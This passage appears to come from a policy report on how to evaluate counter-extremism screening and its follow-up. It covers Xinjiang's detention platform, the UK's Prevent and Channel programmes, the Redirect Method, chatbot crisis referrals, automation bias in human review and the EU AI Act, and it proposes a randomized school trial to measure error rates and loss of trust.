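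These figures don't include an error rate because nobody independent checked whether the people flagged had done anything wrong. The police who investigated them worked for the same authorities that had ordered the campaign, and detainees had no meaningful way to appeal. Human Rights Watch later examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and found that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful behaviour. Most of these people were false positives by any ordinary definition of terrorism, though many may have met the government's own definition of untrustworthiness.

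China had already decided to subdue an entire population in Xinjiang, and it built the platform to help. The case therefore doesn't show that monitoring in a British school or a report from OpenAI leads to mass detention. Britain's courts can order police to delete a child's records, and a Channel panel can't lock anyone up. The 2017 figures also aren't useful for judging the accuracy of current software.

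A shortage of investigators protects innocent people from mass screening only where officials have to investigate before they act. Critics such as Jonas and Harper predicted that mass screening would produce more false leads than investigators could handle, which suggests that a government would soon find it useless and give it up. The authorities in Xinjiang avoided this problem by detaining people without properly investigating them.

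Democracies sometimes relax that requirement for people with fewer rights, as the American visa cases show. The people affected could at least challenge the policy in court, and a judge found it unconstitutional, but by then immigration officers had already arrested some of them.

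## Evaluations of what happens after a flag

A false positive in Xinjiang could put someone in an internment camp, whereas one on a search engine might only show the user an advertisement for a counselling service. To judge how much harm a program does, people need to know both how often it is wrong and what happens after it flags someone.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose monitoring software wrongly flags Leo's homework. If the alert reaches his history teacher, he may spend ten awkward minutes explaining himself before she drops the matter. If the school refers him to Prevent, police open a record that they normally keep for six years, and officers may visit his home. Holly Passmore, a British campaigner against antisemitism, says two officers came to her door three weeks after she returned from a press trip to Israel, because somebody had anonymously referred her. According to a news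 report excerpted by Prevent Watch, the officers called the visit a safeguarding matter and asked whether she planned to return to Israel.

A link to a helpline burdens Leo far less than an investigation, because he can ignore it. The imaginary program with 99% specificity failed the earlier cost-benefit test because each investigation cost £20,000. Suppose it instead shows a helpline advertisement to everyone it flags, at £1 per person, including the cost of any annoyance. About one flag in 1,100 is correct and an attack costs £20 million, so the advertisement pays for itself if it stops at least one in every 18,000 future attackers who see it.

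The program could meet that standard and still be nearly useless. It flags only 90 attackers, so at that rate it would have to run 200 times to stop one attack. With a response this mild, false positives are no longer the main worry, and it is harder to establish whether the program helps anyone.

### Whether Channel helps

The Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) credits Prevent with supporting over 6,000 people away from violent ideologies since 2015. That figure seems to count everyone who accepted support, whether or not they changed. The Home Secretary's letter to the Prevent Commissioner, published by the Home Office, reports that over 5,700 people had consented by March 2025.

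Home Office slides contain a more impressive figure, that 90% of people who left Channel in 2022–23 did so with a reduced risk of radicalization. Anderson asked where the figure came from, and the Home Office couldn't tell him.

Even a properly sourced 90% success rate would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Teachers tend to refer a boy when his behaviour is at its worst, so it may well improve without any intervention. If 85 in 100 such boys would have improved anyway, a 90% success rate would mean Channel helped five of them. Some boys may also only pretend to improve, as Ali did.

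The National Audit Office found evidence that Prevent has a positive impact on people who receive support, though its summary doesn't mention a comparison group. The auditors also said it was "inherently difficult to prove" that the programme reduces terrorism, so they reached no conventional conclusion on value for money. Prevent Watch headed its press statement "National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective", which leaves out the evidence of positive impact. Prevent Watch's other criticisms are fairer. The group says the full audit found that the Home Office had done only limited work to evaluate Channel, had no transparent evaluation strategy and had delayed some of its own research.

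Part of the auditors' difficulty is sample size. Suppose 1% of the people who enter Channel would commit a terrorism offence without support, and support halves that rate. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but only about 1,000 people a year accept support. Researchers will probably have to measure something more common, such as school attendance, contact with the police or a break with extremist friends.

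The existing studies are small or concern other programmes. RAND Europe evaluated the Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which works with people who have already been involved in terrorism. In a sample of 38 cases, 39% made progress towards rejecting extremist beliefs and 58% improved in attitude or motivation. With so few cases, the 39% could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, and Anderson's account of the study gives no comparison group. Anderson also includes four anonymized success stories from Channel, which his team checked against files or with the mentors. These make it likely that Channel sometimes works, but four chosen cases are not enough to estimate how often.

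An older, more discouraging study by the Behavioural Insights Team, once part of the Cabinet Office, examined 33 deradicalization programmes and found two effective and some counterproductive, according to The Times' *Most programmes to stop radicalisation are failing*. (The newspaper gives the ineffective share as "more than 95 per cent", but 31 of 33 is 94%.) The programmes ran in places like schools, youth centres and sports clubs, so the results are poor evidence about one-to-one mentoring. Press coverage concentrated on the totals, not on whom the team compared participants with. The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’* relays a report that many of the programmes had evaluated themselves and claimed success rates above 90%, which is a good reason to distrust the 90% on the slides.

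Lewis and Marsden (2025), in *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, reviewed research on schemes that, like Channel, assess a person and arrange individual support. They concluded that the effectiveness of these approaches "remains poorly understood" because there are still no robust impact evaluations. They also found that factors such as trust, expertise and good working relationships help these schemes run well.

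Better evidence on Channel may arrive by the end of 2026, when the final report of an evaluation by Ipsos and University College London, co-led by Paul Gill, is due. Ministers promised "a full evaluation" in the Home Office's *The response to the Independent Review of Prevent*. The team planned to use police data and case files, survey practitioners and interview people who had been through Channel. Anderson warned that the evaluation would depend on getting enough responses, and officials don't expect it to capture long-term effects.

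Comparing people who accept Channel with those who refuse it could mislead, because those who accept may already have been readier to change. The inconsistency between panels that worries the auditors could provide a fairer test. If two boys have similar files and only one gets a mentor because his local panel is more cautious, researchers could learn something about mentoring by comparing what happens to them.

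It also matters which part of the support works. Prevent Watch reviewed 38 published case studies for *Why the Channel programme linked to the Prevent strategy* and found that the successes depended on mentoring, counselling, youth clubs, housing support and mental health care. The Home Office presumably picked stories that would reassure the public, so the cases may not be typical. But if ordinary help accounts for most of the benefit, software could direct people to it without involving counter-terrorism police.

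### Redirecting people to support

The best-known attempt to do this is the Redirect Method, which the British company Moonshot and Google's Jigsaw unit developed in 2016. Moonshot lists searches that suggest an interest in extremism and buys advertisements that appear with the results, so nobody needs to learn the searcher's name. Early versions led people to videos that countered extremist arguments, and later ones have also offered counselling.

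Reports of the method's success often mix up how many people saw an advertisement, how many responded and how many changed.

| Campaign | Reach | Uptake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot figures published in 2018 | 56,000 attempts | 1,300 people redirected | None reported |
| All US counties, May–November 2019 | Over 200,000 advertisements shown | Over 4,500 clicks | None reported |
| Ontario and Quebec, 2021–22 | Advertisements reached users 44,508 times | 786 visited a support site, 22 began a conversation, 4 registered | At least one person moved away from violent impulses |

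The 2018 figures come from Axios' *‘Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018), which says the strategy "worked" on the 1,300. The 2019 figures come from the Washington Institute. In both campaigns, a little over 2% of attempts led to a click, which is a respectable rate for an online advertisement, though a click shows only that somebody was curious.

A RAND study of an earlier campaign had the same problem. Users clicked about as often as they do on most advertisements, but the researchers couldn't show that the campaign changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour (Chicago Policy Review, *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?*, 2019). According to a description published by the European Commission (2023), the method's operators evaluate every campaign in-house, typically using measures such as clicks and average watch time.

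Euronews (2018) reported that people who searched for far-right topics were 48% more likely than others to click on advertisements for mental health services. This suggests that offering them these services is suitable, but the comparison covers only interest in help, not what the help achieved.

The Canadian pilot followed people furthest. Moonshot's *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* describes advertisements for confidential counselling aimed at people looking at incel or violent far-right material. Roughly one showing in 2,000 led to a conversation. Most of the 22 people who made contact did so in the last two months, and 64% got in touch outside working hours or at weekends. Staff also worried about coping with demand if the campaign succeeded, and one of the two teams said it could not have supported all 15 of its clients if they had texted on the same day.

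The pilot had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the man or woman with violent impulses would have improved anyway. Its targeting was also loose. Of the 786 visitors, Moonshot identifies 26 who were watching influential incel channels and 39 who had used high-risk search terms. Advertisements appeared beside searches such as "how to kill black people", but also beside searches for *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery that a history student might well look up. Moonshot acknowledges that a search doesn't reveal intent. That would be a serious objection to referring someone to the police, but a student who is wrongly shown an advertisement loses only a second or two.

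Soft responses can still go wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021) describes a Redirect campaign that sent people to an unsuitable alternative. To help catch such mistakes, Moonshot could show the offer to a random half of the people who make a risky search and compare what both halves search for next. VOX-Pol's *Redirect Method* lists work by Facebook and campaign groups that used A/B testing on messages against extremism, so this kind of test is feasible.

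Chatbots could make a more personal offer of help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, to connect users in crisis with human services. When a chatbot detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine finds a suitable service among 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. In April 2026 it was testing an extension to violent extremism, which would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). The company had set no release date, and there were no results to report. The size of the network doesn't show whether a helpline volunteer in a given country can help someone who admires a mass shooter.

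ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, plausibly argues that a chatbot that simply ends the conversation may leave a person without support and nobody aware of the problem. His company hadn't decided whether to alert the authorities about dangerous users, and that decision could affect whether people talk at all. Counsellors in Quebec thought their clients opened up partly because they knew that using the service wasn't the same as calling the emergency number. A service that might call the police should tell users so before they start, and its evaluators should check how many then leave.

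### Passing people to other services

Redirection relies on people to seek help themselves. Since April 2025 the British government has also tried to improve what happens when Prevent turns someone away. In a pilot across nine local authorities, officials from different agencies met every month to discuss people who posed a risk of violence, or had a worrying interest in mass violence, but weren't a terrorist concern. They checked on each person's progress between meetings.

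The pilot handled around 50 cases in 12 months, or between five and six per authority. Anderson had heard early on that officials set it up too fast and with too little guidance. Anderson had also heard that so few cases were coming through that they were considering a lower threshold in some areas. A lower threshold would have brought in more cases, but perhaps of people who didn't need the meetings.

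According to the Home Secretary's letter, the evaluation produced practical minimum standards for handing cases over. The letter doesn't report whether the 50 people got help, whether they became less dangerous or how similar people fared elsewhere. A small pilot can reveal practical problems, such as agencies not returning each other's calls, but it can't show that monthly meetings prevent violence. A larger pilot could at least compare pilot areas with similar areas without the meetings, by counting how many people were still in contact with a service six months later.

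The Children's Commissioner wants a much broader change, with anyone who worries that a child might commit violence referring them to a multi-agency child protection team. Those teams would need better information than Prevent has been getting. Education Business' *Two-thirds of Prevent referrals from schools sent back* reports that 60% of child referrals lacked information on mental health and neurodevelopmental needs.

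### Whether human review catches mistakes

Companies and governments usually promise that a person will check each flag. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

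A study of child protection is more encouraging, and closer to Prevent. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible abuse see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether anyone should investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, although nobody had told them about the fault.

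One likely reason for the difference is that the call-takers had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, while the radiologists had only the scan that the AI had supposedly read. Leo's safeguarding lead is in a similar position to the call-takers, while someone at a chatbot company who reads little beyond the flagged conversation is more like the radiologists. Neither study involved extremism, but they suggest that human review works much better when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. Reviewers could also record their own opinion before seeing the score, and managers could slip in cases they already know to be harmless to see how many get through.

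### Notice, complaints and deletion

People can appeal a flag only if they know about it. Platforms reverse many removals when users complain, but most people referred to Prevent never learn of the referral. Telling them could warn somebody who is planning an attack. Police could reduce that risk by telling people only after closing the case and finding no continuing concern.

The government accepts the case for independent handling of complaints. In a progress report on its reforms, the Home Office argued that upholding justified complaints and publicly rejecting unfounded ones "can only enhance public trust". The complaints unit received 55 complaints in its first year and judged that about half deserved a proper investigation, many of them about training materials. By July 2025 it had not formally ruled on any. It couldn't compel anyone to cooperate or enforce a decision, and Anderson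 saw no sign that it had improved perceptions of Prevent.

The unit has since moved to the office of the Independent Prevent Commissioner, and officials are due to report by the end of 2026 on whether it should have legal powers. Prevent Watch objects that the Commissioner's terms of reference allow his reports to be "delayed, restricted or withheld" if publishing them would probably harm how Prevent functions. That rule could arguably cover a report showing that many referrals were mistaken, although such a report would be among the most useful he could publish.

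Deleting the records of cleared people should reduce the lasting harm of a false positive, but only if police remove the copies in their other databases too. Deletion also makes it impossible to learn later whether police cleared the right people. A separate research file that omits names and that police can't access would preserve most of the evidence while protecting the people in it.

Publishing error figures would make unsupported claims harder to sustain. Nobody knew the method behind the "90%" figure, for example, and an official who had to publish that method would have found this out quickly. But publishing error figures doesn't correct anyone's record, and there is little evidence on whether it makes agencies more accurate.

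### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Union has gone further than Britain. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by analysing their interests, behaviour or movements.

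The Act still lets AI support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. So if Leo lived in France, police couldn't use a program to score his risk of becoming a terrorist from his age, friends and browsing history, but they could use AI to help search his messages if he had already sent a bomb threat.

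Because of the word "solely", a police system that combines profiling with other evidence may avoid the ban and count as "high-risk" instead. Its developers must then meet standards for accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

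The ban also concerns predictions of crime, and holding extreme views isn't generally a crime, so a program that only predicts who will adopt such views may not be covered. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and it doesn't govern how British police use AI in Britain.

### An evaluation of errors and trust together

The staggered comparison of schools described earlier, which counts how often pupils and parents bring concerns to staff, could also measure the software's false positives. Suppose 40 schools with 1,000 pupils each agree to take part, and researchers draw lots to decide which ten start using the software in each of four terms. Parents and pupils know about the trial from the beginning. In the first three terms, the schools still waiting for the software serve as the comparison group. If a terrorist attack makes everyone more anxious, it will affect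 both groups.

Suppose the software has flagged 400 of the 40,000 pupils once all 40 schools have started. Researchers combine the files of all 400 with those of 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged pupils, remove names and scores, and shuffle them. Two trained reviewers then independently judge each file against a written definition of a real concern, without knowing which pupils the software flagged. The files should include what teachers know as well as the data the software used, or the reviewers may repeat its mistakes.

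If the reviewers find a real concern about 100 of the flagged pupils, the positive predictive value is 25%. If they also find a real concern about four of the 2,000 unflagged pupils they review, the software probably missed about 80 pupils across all the schools, which gives a sensitivity of about 56%. With only four such cases, the true sensitivity could be from 33% to 82%. Reviewing more pupils who scored just below the threshold would narrow that range, because that is probably where most of the missed cases are.

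This part of the trial intrudes on 2,000 pupils whom nobody suspected. It would need consent and independent ethical approval. Reviewers should be able to identify a pupil to the school only in an emergency. Pupils who refuse may differ from the rest, so the researchers should publish how many refuse.

The reviewers' opinions don't prove what a pupil will do, so researchers should also follow both groups for several years through school, health and police records. They would look for violence and for harm to wrongly flagged pupils, such as exclusions or falling attendance. Even 40,000 pupils will probably include no future terrorists, so the trial could test whether software finds children who need help but not whether it finds attackers.

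To learn more about trust, a university team would survey pupils, parents and staff in all 40 schools before the first school starts and again every term. The team would ask whether they had avoided a lawful subject and whether they would tell a teacher about a friend who talked of hurting people. The survey should include extra Muslim pupils, because an overall average could hide a large loss of trust among them. The number of schools matters more than the number of pupils, since one badly handled false alarm could change the answers of a whole school.

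The same trial could compare responses to a flag. Where staff see no immediate danger, the researchers could randomly offer some pupils a talk with a teacher and others a link to a confidential service, then check who was still getting help three months later. Before the first school starts, the organizers should publish the error rate and the loss of trust at which they would switch the software off.
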